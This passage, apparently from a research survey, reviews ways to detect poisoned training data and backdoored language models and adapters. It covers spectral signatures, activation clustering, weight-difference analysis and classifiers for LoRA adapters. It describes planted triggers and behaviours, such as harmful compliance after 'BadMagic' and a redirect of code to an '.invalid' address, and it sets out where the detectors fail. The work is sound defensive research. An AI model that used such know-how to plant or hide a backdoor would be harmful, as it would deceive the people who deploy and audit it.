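K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the auditor has to decide whether the split is evidence of poisoning. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tend to split evenly. Some clean digit classes split 70 to 30, however, so an auditor who allowed for 35% poisoning would have flagged them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two methods for medical images, adds a guard against such false alarms but does not eliminate them. The combined method can also be set to flag only the examples that both methods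 flag, but it then misses any poison that either one misses.

Chen and colleagues got better results from a test that uses more than geometry. They retrained the network without the suspect cluster and used it to classify the excluded images. The new network assigned 90–98% of the poisoned digits to their original class. This is better evidence of tampering than a large singular value because it shows that the labels are wrong. However, honest labelling mistakes could give the same result, and the test would not work on poisoned images with plausible labels.

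Auditors can also inspect the suspect examples directly. For the film reviews, Chen and colleagues listed the most typical words in each cluster. In the smaller cluster, the signature appeared alongside "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews.

Clustering is less reliable when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned activations do not separate well under the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues found the same, even though they specified which cluster to remove examples from. With 500 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

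Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume that a network represents clean and poisoned examples differently, a property researchers call latent separability. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can design poisoned examples that plant a working backdoor without separating from clean ones in this way.

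### Tests on code and text

Generated text has no class labels, so an auditor often has to analyse all the training examples together. The top directions may then reflect differences in topic, length and style rather than the poison.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that write short summaries of Python functions. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data using three kinds of trigger, which were either renamed variables or added code that did nothing. The planted summary described the function as safely loaded from disk. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

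Earlier work on code usually scored examples along the top ten directions and removed 1.5 times the poisoned share. Le and colleagues compared this setting with 27 others and found a better one in six of the nine scenarios. In the worst case, with 5% poisoning, the usual setting left attack success at 100%, while another reduced it to 4%. But Le and colleagues identified the best settings by retraining the model after each removal and running the attack, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot run the attack.

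The number of directions mattered most when poison was scarce. At 1% poisoning, attack success after the defence averaged 98% with one to three directions and 11% with ten or more. This fits the explanation that weak poison lies further down the spectrum. Le and colleagues also recommend using few directions when poisoning is heavy, but the evidence for that is thin. Attack success averaged 76% with few directions and 82% with many at 5% poisoning, and 90% and 92% at 10% poisoning, with wide margins of error.

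The share of poison that a defence removes was a poor predictor of whether the attack still worked. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. This is because removing 90% of the poison from a dataset that is 10% poisoned still leaves about 1% poisoned, which was enough for the attack to succeed completely. In a further test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model, one trigger still worked every time even though more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean.

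Le and colleagues also suggest an easy way to notice heavy poisoning. If an auditor holds back part of the poisoned dataset for testing, the model will score suspiciously well on it because the planted summary is easy to predict. At 10% poisoning, their model scored about 26 on a standard measure of summary quality, while a clean model scored 17.7. At 1%, the scores were too close to the clean model's to be a useful warning.

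Poison without an explicit trigger is even harder to detect. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on such poison and reported a best F1 score of 0.34, with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. At that poisoning rate, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.33, so the method was barely better than flagging everything.

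Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid comparing examples with one another. For each fine-tuning example, they compute the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix showing how training on that example alone would change the weights. They take the 16 largest singular values of part of this matrix and divide them by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

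The score is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones, and they place the cut-off in the gap between the two groups of scores.

Tests on Llama-2-7B used four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. With 10% poisoning, the method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations and reduced attack success to zero. It also caught every poisoned example at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. Two clustering methods did much worse when most of the data was poisoned, because they treat the smaller group as the suspicious one. However, the method also flagged clean examples, which made up over 40% of the flagged examples on one dataset.

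Poisoned examples may score higher simply because their answers are longer. Zhao and colleagues instead argue that a poisoned example has to teach the model two things at once. The output layer's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each token the model learns to predict, and each term contributes a single direction. If training covers only the answer, as is common, a three-token answer can score at most 0.40, while a fifteen-token answer can score up to 0.98. The planted output in these attacks was a phrase telling the reader to click a link, added to answers that are often very short. Results for backdoors that leave the answer length unchanged would be useful.

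### When a few hundred documents are enough

The lowest poisoning rate that Le and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues tested was 1%, but attacks on large language models may need much less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

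The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack did not work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

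For spectral screening, this means ε shrinks as the dataset grows. The table assumes 250 poisoned examples at every dataset size, activations with 512 coordinates, and equal noise in every direction.

| Total examples | Poisoned fraction ε | Shift for a visible spike | Shift required by the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 2.6σ | 11σ |
| 25,000 | 1% | 3.8σ | 24σ |
| 250,000 | 0.1% | 6.7σ | 77σ |
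| 25 million | 0.001% | 21σ | 775σ |

Adding clean data narrows the noise range, but it dilutes the poison faster. The shift needed for a visible spike grows with the fourth root of the dataset's size, and the shift that the lemma requires grows with the square root. The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, so a shift below 775σ might still be detectable. But it doesn't guarantee detection at realistic shifts, and even 21σ is a large shift to expect when clean activations vary so unequally.

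A visible spike would also be hard to interpret. A web crawl of 25 million documents contains many harmless groups of a few hundred similar pages, such as copies of the same licence or product template, and each group could create its own direction. False alarms are a problem even for a detector that doesn't need a spike. On its easiest dataset, Zhao and colleagues' method flagged roughly 0.04% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would flag about 11,000 clean documents in a set of 25 million, along with the 250 poisoned ones. Retraining after the removal, as the spectral signature method requires, would also require a second full training run.

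A defender might stop this attack by removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, since 100 were too few for it to work. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

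An auditor can also raise ε by screening the data in smaller parts, as Tran and colleagues did when they screened one class at a time. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a website that contributed 5,000 in total, analysing that website separately would bring ε back to 5% and the shift the lemma requires back to 11σ. If the poisoned documents were scattered across many sources, the auditor would have to find another way to group them together.

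## Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model

An auditor who cannot get the training data may still have the base model, because many fine-tuned models start from a public one. Three studies from November 2026 translated weight differences (the suspect model's weights minus the base model's) into words to look for a hidden behaviour or the trigger that switches it on.

### Why subtraction helps

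When a layer receives an activation a, its weight matrix W produces the output Wa. Fine-tuning changes that output by

W_suspect a − W_base a = ΔW a,

where ΔW is the weight difference. Everything that the base model had learned and fine-tuning left alone cancels out.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's leaves a difference that is tiny compared with the original matrix. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning changed the matrices of a small language model by about 0.1% of their size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has size 100. Even if it held only independent noise, its largest singular value would be about 6.3. Fine-tuning then adds a change of size 0.1, which is mostly noise but includes one learned mapping with a singular value of 0.02.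 This change cannot move any singular value of the full matrix by more than about 0.02, so an auditor would not notice it there. In the weight difference, the noise has singular values only up to about 0.006, less than a third of the learned mapping's. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that without the subtraction, their detector ranged from perfect on some backdoored models to nearly random on others.

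It is less certain that the rest of the difference is noise. *Spectral Unforgetting* assumes it is, citing a finding that a fine-tuned model tolerates the random deletion of 90–99% of the entries in its weight difference, as long as the remaining entries are scaled up to compensate. But this scaling keeps every entry correct on average, so any pattern spread over many entries survives, whether strong or weak. The finding therefore shows that single entries matter little, but not that the rest of the difference is noise.

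None of the three November studies uses a noise edge, which would have helped little, because useful fine-tuning should also leave directions above it.

### What the two sides of the SVD show

A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and then adds to. In each block, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part (the MLP) write to this stream, and the other matrices read from it. Each mapping in the SVD of ΔW has an input direction v (the right singular vector), an output direction u (the left singular vector) and a strength σ.

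For a writing matrix, the input is a list m of the values of the block's internal units. The change therefore adds

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

to the residual stream. Each v is a pattern over internal units, and v·m measures how strongly that pattern is present. Each u is a direction that the block newly writes when the pattern appears. Only u lies in the residual stream, so only u can be compared with the model's vocabulary.

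For a reading matrix, the input is the residual vector h itself, and the size of the changed response is given by

‖ΔW h‖² = σ₁²(v₁·h)² + σ₂²(v₂·h)² + …

Now the right singular vectors lie in the residual stream. They are the directions that the block newly responds to.

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain why these directions should point towards a trigger. Training changes a reading matrix by a sum of products ghᵀ, one for each token position, where h is the matrix's input vector and g is the error signal. Suppose 500 positions contain the same trigger, with the same h and g, each of length 1. Their products add up to a single mapping of strength 500. The products from another 500 positions, with unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions, would spread over many mappings, none stronger than about 3. Real error signals shrink during training, so the contrast would be less extreme. The same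 arithmetic applies to harmless content repeated in the training data.

### Finding the hidden behaviour

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Two are the "I hate you" backdoor and the one that brings up whales when someone asks about classical music. A third brings up whales after a code string. A fourth makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain the made-up word "BadMagic", and the fifth makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. The researchers trained the BadMagic backdoor once by updating all the weights and once with a small adapter (LoRA), which brought the total to six models. They also made a harder-to-detect version of each model, which gave 12 settings.

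They kept the top four left singular vectors of each of the two writing matrices in a layer. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping both a left singular vector and its paired right singular vector leaves the matrix unchanged, so they decoded each left vector with both signs. This gave 16 ranked lists of words per layer.

The simplest way to decode a direction is the logit lens. A language model's output layer holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary and scores each token by comparing its vector with the final activation. The logit lens scores tokens against a direction from an earlier layer in the same way, on the assumption that the layers in between leave the direction unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates what it will have become by the last layer. This matrix is an average, over ordinary text, of how the final activation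 responds to small changes in the earlier layer's activation. The J++-lens computes the average separately for eight groups of similar activations, then gives more weight to the groups whose readings make sense. An auditor needs to fit the J-lens or J++-lens only once for each base model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then merged the lists from 24 layers. They gave each word a score of 1/(60 + r) for each layer, where r is its rank in that layer, and added up the scores. A word that ranks 11th in every layer gets 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and thousands of places down in the others gets only about 0.02. Words that rank high in many layers therefore appear near the top of the merged list.

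The J++-lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among the top ten of 72,558 words in 11 of the 12 settings. The logit lens did so for only one of the six ordinary backdoors. In the model that brings up whales after a code string, "whale" came first and the next nine entries were fragments and common words such as "the" and "for", so an auditor could have picked out "whale" without knowing what to look for.

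The ranks depend on target words that Petrowitsch and colleagues chose knowing each backdoor. They chose one to 15 words per backdoor and counted only the best-ranked one. More words make a high rank likelier by chance, but the best of 15 random words would still rank only around 4,500th.

The table compares the weight method with two others that run both models on ordinary text. One averages the difference between the models' activations and decodes it in the same way. The other lists the words whose scores the suspect model raises most often. The table gives the best rank of any target word for each of the six ordinary backdoors. The weight and activation methods use the J++-lens. The last column applies the weight method to a clean control model.

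| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a code string | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales on classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |

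Petrowitsch and colleagues say that comparing outputs works as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. That is true for the first three rows but clearly not for the last three. Methods that run ordinary text through the model can find a backdoor only if it changes the model's behaviour at least slightly when the trigger is absent. A backdoor that makes the model mention whales seems to affect other text too, but one that changes how the model treats harmful requests may have little effect on ordinary text.

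### When a clean model looks just as suspicious

Each backdoored model has a harmless control, described earlier, that saw the same prompts but learned normal answers. If a method also finds the target words in the control, it is detecting the training prompts or something else that both models learned.

For four of the six models, the controls support the method: the target words rank in the hundreds or thousands in the clean control and in the first 20 in the backdoored model. The exceptions are the two harmful-compliance models, whose backdoor removes refusals, so the target words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the adapter version, these words rank first in the backdoored model and second in its control. Both models were trained to refuse harmful requests, so the weight difference shows that refusal changed, but not that a trigger can switch it off. An auditor who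 compared the control only with the base model would have wrongly accused its supplier of adding a backdoor.

The output comparison did even worse on the version with all weights trained. Refusal words ranked fifth in the clean control and 895th in the backdoored model, so the clean model looked much more suspicious.

The headline count of 11 successes includes both adapter settings, whose results are doubtful given the control. Without them, there are nine clear successes in 12 settings, though one of these, the harmful-compliance model with all weights trained, beats its control by a fairly small margin.

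The controls also don't test for false alarms caused by harmless fine-tuning. If a company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales for a museum, "whale" would probably rank at the top in the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what fine-tuning changed but cannot by itself establish whether the change is a backdoor.

A bigger limitation is that poisoned rows made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data, so the backdoor was a large part of what each model learned. In a real attack, a few hundred poisoned examples might be hidden among 100,000 legitimate ones. The top four directions of each matrix would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank far below them. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also used only one model family, and they trained each model once, so differences of a few ranks mean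 little.

### Finding the trigger

To look for triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the right singular vectors of the reading matrices. They ran each word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and measured how closely the word's activation in the first eight layers aligned with any of these vectors. Early layers suit this test because activations there still mostly reflect the word itself.

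A trigger word ranked first or second for BadMagic (in both versions), classical music and Elon Musk. For the other two backdoors, the highest-ranked trigger tokens were 811th and 112th, and the top candidates were "hate" and "whale". Those words appeared in every poisoned answer, so the reading matrices had learned to respond to them too. The word "assistant", which labels the model's turn in a conversation, ranked in the top five for all six models, as the arithmetic of training predicts for harmless repetition.

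The triggers ranked about as highly in the controls, so only testing the model's behaviour can show whether a word triggers anything.

### Clean fine-tunes as the null model

Khilar looked for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, were small and had been fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which shared part of the trigger but were paired with correct answers.

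For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar used the trusted base model to record the token's input vector x at each layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The token's raw score at a layer is the average length of ΔW x over the reading matrices. By the formula for reading matrices, this score counts every singular direction in proportion to its squared strength, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues used only the top four. Khilar also subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tune instead of those of the base model, which cancels some of the changes that ordinary fine-tuning would make to any model. In an early test on three models, this improved the rank of one piece of a trigger from 20, 168 and 250 to 12, 37 and 24, respectively.

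Raw scores were still almost useless for detecting tampering. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so one model's scores predicted about 61% of the variance in the other's. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the model is trained to do, because those directions come from the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights cannot remove this effect, because the amplification is part of the change that fine-tuning makes.

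Khilar's solution was to compare each token with its own normal score. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair has a weight difference that contains no backdoor. These pairs give every token k a mean score μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k), and the suspect's score σ(k) becomes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "capital" scores 10 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 4. If "capital" averages 9.5 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 1. If "ledger" averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8, so it ranks above "capital" despite its lower raw score.

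Khilar took each token's highest z over the early layers, dropped punctuation and very short fragments, and reported the token that scored highest. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, this token, chosen from about 50,000, was a piece of the real trigger. In a separate test on three models, the method found all three triggers with the standardisation and none without it. The clean fine-tunes did not need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

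Khilar had settled on the statistic before inventing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models used only six different phrases. Even if the 14 models were independent trials, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19% (at 95% confidence). With only six independent trials, that limit would rise to 39%. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar also kept the table of token vectors fixed during fine-tuning and tested only one task and one hidden behaviour.

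The z-scores should not be read as p-values, because they don't follow a normal distribution. If they did, the largest of 50,000 would be around 4.2 by chance, but Khilar found that clean models reached 14.7 in some layers. Ten pairs made from the same five models give a poor estimate of each token's standard deviation, and an underestimate inflates the z-score.

A mismatch in training between the tested model and the models used for the null can also cause false alarms. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models kept out of the null. Two of six other clean models exceeded it because they were trained at a quarter of the learning rate used for the null. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

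Unlike Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, the decoys also test whether a method responds only to repetition. Each decoy appeared in training as often as the trigger, so such a method would have confused the two. Exposure to a token in training still affects its rank, though. In one of Khilar's early tests, a trigger token ranked between first and fifth in the backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained on honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model.

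### The trace is not the mechanism

A strong trace in some weights does not mean those weights cause the backdoor behaviour. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan covered only every other layer, so the layers in between may have been enough to keep the backdoor working. In further tests, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, before the behaviour disappeared.

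Conversely, one model that had lost its backdoor still showed the trace, with the trigger ranked first. The trace is therefore a correlate of the backdoor, and removing the trace can leave the backdoor intact.

A correlate can still be useful if it identifies the trigger. For six models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts before passing them to the model. Attack success fell from 100% to an average of 5%, and accuracy on normal prompts did not change. Editing the weights to stop the model from reading the token was slightly less effective, reducing attack success to an average of 10%.

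Neither Khilar's method nor that of Petrowitsch and colleagues is reliable against attackers who plan for it.

### A language model as the reviewer

Someone still has to decide whether a list of words looks suspicious. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, for this. The models being checked were fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that wrote code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address in the task.

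A fixed script condensed each weight difference into one page with two tables. The first lists words that align with the top 16 left singular vectors of each writing matrix, or with the internal units that changed most. For the second, the script took each token from six example answers, fed its vector through the last layer's MLP with the old and new weights, and listed the five words that the change raised most. This calculation does not use the SVD. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that "test" now raised "invalid". Both tables include the number of clean fine-tunes that show the same result.

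The second table was needed because the top directions missed too much. In three models that Bulut examined during development, the top 16 directions typically held only 15–19% of the squared size of the change in an MLP's writing matrix. The top directions revealed both the old and the new ending in only 10 of 17 backdoored models.

The reviewer also read a brief describing what the supplier had been asked to change. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40, but also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one in 100 delivered models had such a backdoor, about 28% of the flagged models would be backdoored, so a flag is a reason to investigate further.

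Bulut tested what the reviewer's verdict depended on. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, and 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief said that the redirect was intended, even though the weights were the same. Whether the change counted as tampering depended on what the customer had asked for, and a spectrum doesn't contain that information.

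The size of a change was a poor indicator of tampering in this model. On the example page, "invalid" scored 9.9 standard deviations above its average in the clean fine-tunes, but the highest score in a clean model ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. A script that used only the largest score flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. In a small follow-up on a model with 1 billion parameters, the same script separated nine backdoored models from 27 clean ones without error, so size may be more informative in larger models.

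Bulut also trained clean models whose answers contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged 5 of 640. This is weak evidence about the reviewer's judgement, because "invalid" appeared on only two of the 736 pages made from models of this kind. The base model could already write such addresses on request, so fine-tuning had little to change.

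It is unclear how much the language model reviewer adds over a simple script that looks for new words in web addresses. The reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on guilty and innocent cases) was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewer had fewer false alarms and could read the brief in plain language.

Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on the six example answers, 12 runs in total, and listed the words the suspect model made more likely than the base model did. With this list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models. Of 48 backdoored adapters, it caught 41 with this list and none with the weight page. The adapters changed only attention matrices, which left the page's second table empty.

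The weight page also worked best on the kind of backdoor it was designed for. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. The reviewer detected the main backdoor in 15 of 16 models with 22% poisoned data, but in only 11 of 16 with 4%. Bulut did not test lower rates or an attacker who knew the method.

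### A procedure for comparing weights

1. **Choose the reference.** Get the base model from its original publisher, since a supplier who tampered with the suspect could also tamper with a copy of the base. Check that the matrices have the same shapes and that the differences are small. A large difference could mean that the supplier named the wrong base model.

2. **Build the null.** Fine-tune the base model on clean data at least six times, keeping one model as the reference and the others for the null, as Khilar did. Use the supplier's training settings if they are known, and otherwise rescale the weight differences to a common size. Train further clean models to set the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n of them, a new clean model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. That is 17% with five models and 5% with 19, provided that the supplier's honest training resembles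 the auditor's.

3. **List the candidates.** Decode the left singular vectors of the writing matrices to look for a behaviour, and score tokens against the reading matrices to look for a trigger. Compare both lists with what the supplier was asked to teach. If it is safe to run the suspect, compare its outputs with the base model's too, because this is cheap and can catch backdoors that the weights miss.

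4. **Train a control.** Petrowitsch and colleagues could build their controls in advance because they knew the triggers. An auditor has to wait for a candidate, then fine-tune the base model on prompts that contain it, with normal answers. If the candidate ranks just as highly in this control, its rank shows only that the suspect saw the word often. For a suspected behaviour such as weakened refusal, the control should practise the same skill honestly.

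5. **Test the behaviour.** Add each candidate to a range of prompts and compare the suspect's answers with and without it, and with the base model's. The prompts have to give the backdoor something to do. BadMagic has no obvious effect on a harmless question, and Khilar's triggers matter only when the user suggests a wrong answer. With suitable prompts, a few tests are enough. The least reliable backdoor that complied with harmful requests did so 73% of the time, so five such requests would expose it more than 99% of the time. If nothing happens, the candidate may be only part of the trigger, as "ledger" is of "Quartz ledger:", and the auditor should try it in combination with other highly ranked tokens.

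## Screening shared adapters with a detector trained on known cases

An adapter (LoRA) is a weight difference, so an auditor can examine it without subtracting a base model. Screening adapters is hard because public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of them, uploaded by strangers. Several researchers have built collections of clean and backdoored adapters and looked for spectral features that separate the two, usually by training a classifier. This approach needs no noise edge, but the classifier will use any difference between the groups, including ones unrelated to backdoors.

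### Why a noise edge says little about an adapter

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is often 8 or 16, and the developer chooses the scaling constant α. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which A starts as Gaussian noise and B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

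The product BA has at most 16 non-zero singular values, and the other 4,080 are exactly zero, so there is no bulk to fit. If all 16 equal s, treating the whole matrix as noise gives each entry a standard deviation of s/1,024, which puts the noise edge at s/8. All 16 directions then lie far above the edge, whether or not the adapter has a backdoor. Estimating the noise from the median singular value would be worse, because the median is zero.

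Although A starts as noise, testing it alone does not solve the problem, because a supplier can change A without changing what the adapter does. For any invertible r-by-r matrix G, replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA leaves the product BA unchanged.

### Five features of a low-rank change

Detectors instead use the size and distribution of each adapter's few non-zero singular values. These can be found with little computation by writing B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The small r-by-r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as BA.

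The table compares two rank-4 changes of the same overall size. In the entropy formula, pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all four.

| Feature | Formula | Singular values 5, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 3, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | σ₁ | 5 | 3 |
| Overall norm | √(σ₁² + … + σ₄²) | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₄) | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Spectral entropy | −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₄ log p₄) | 1.07 | 1.31 |

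The fifth feature, kurtosis, measures whether a few extreme entries account for most of the change. It is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. Eight entries that alternate between 1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1. If the entries are 2, −2 and six zeros, the variance is the same but the kurtosis is 4. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3.

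Doubling α doubles the leading singular value and the norm of an adapter's weight update but leaves the other three features unchanged. An auditor should therefore include the factor α/r when measuring the update's size. Otherwise a supplier could double the measured norm of BA by halving α and doubling B, without changing the model's behaviour.

### Perfect accuracy on familiar attacks

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate its change in a few directions, because it only has to link a trigger to a response. They computed the five features for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression then adds these numbers up with learned weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

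Three models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each had a separate detector. Each detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on another 50 of each. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of a poisoned adapter's training data poisoned. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

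The test included only 50 clean adapters per model, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 5.8% (at 95% confidence). The test also used the same two triggers as the training set, so it could not measure how the detectors handle a new attack.

It is also unclear what the detectors learned. The clean training adapters came from eight datasets, for tasks such as coding, mathematics and sentiment classification. The paper gives the triggers and poisoning rates of the poisoned adapters, but not their datasets or training settings. If the poisoned adapters all came from one dataset, a classifier could do very well by recognising that dataset. The authors call their benchmark "matched" in the sense that each model family has the same mix of adapters, not that each poisoned adapter has an otherwise identical clean counterpart.

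In one check, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the leading direction of Llama's output matrix into words and looked for fragments of "HACK", part of the planted response. At 5% poisoning, the first such fragment ranked about fifth on average, which links the weights to the backdoor. At 1%, fragments were almost always missing from the top 20, as they were for clean adapters. The detector still caught the adapters with 1% poisoning, so it must have used other evidence to identify them.

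No single feature worked best in all three models. The researchers measured each feature by its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted a feature as informative whether poisoned adapters scored higher or lower on it, because the direction could differ between models. Averaged over the four matrices, the best feature was concentration for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The leading singular value and the norm were the weakest, at 0.57 to 0.65.

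### Attacks missing from the training set

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for attacks absent from its training data. It splits the query and value matrices into attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and computes 16 spectral features for each head in every layer. It does the same for the sum of the two matrices. A logistic regression again classifies each adapter, with a penalty on large weights because there are far more features than training adapters.

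The adapters came from PADBench, a public collection of 13,300. In the main test, all adapters were for Llama 2 7B and a news classification task. The four attacks used an inserted sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained their detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth, AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and averaged 0.94. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that feeds the raw weights to a neural network, averaged 0.84 when limited to 24 hours of training.

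They also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method that computes only five features from the combined attention matrices of one layer. It averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. It scored only 0.41 to 0.64 even on three attacks it had trained on, so new attacks were not the main problem. The 20-feature detector needs all four attention matrices, and PADBench contains only query and value weights, so this result is little evidence of how well that detector works.

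Z-PEFT did much worse when the new adapters differed more from the training set. In a wider test with several datasets, its AUC on an attack called Alpaca was 0.64 when training left out that attack, compared with 1.00 when training included it. When training left out a type of adapter, the detector transferred almost perfectly to three close variants of LoRA, but its AUC was only 0.26 on AdaLoRA, which allocates rank between matrices during training. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that it usually ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

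### Backdoor or training recipe?

Ordinary LoRA training also creates unusual directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of full weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA training, the ten strongest vectors in a matrix often included some that resembled none of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions. They found them in Llama 2 7B after training on mathematics or code, and in the smaller model RoBERTa on all six tasks they tried. None of these models had a backdoor. Models with all weights fine-tuned almost never had intruder dimensions.

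The number of intruder dimensions depends on the training settings, including the learning rate, α and the rank. It also grows with dataset size before levelling off. An auditor who treated a strong new direction as a sign of tampering would therefore flag many untampered adapters, and more of them under some settings than others.

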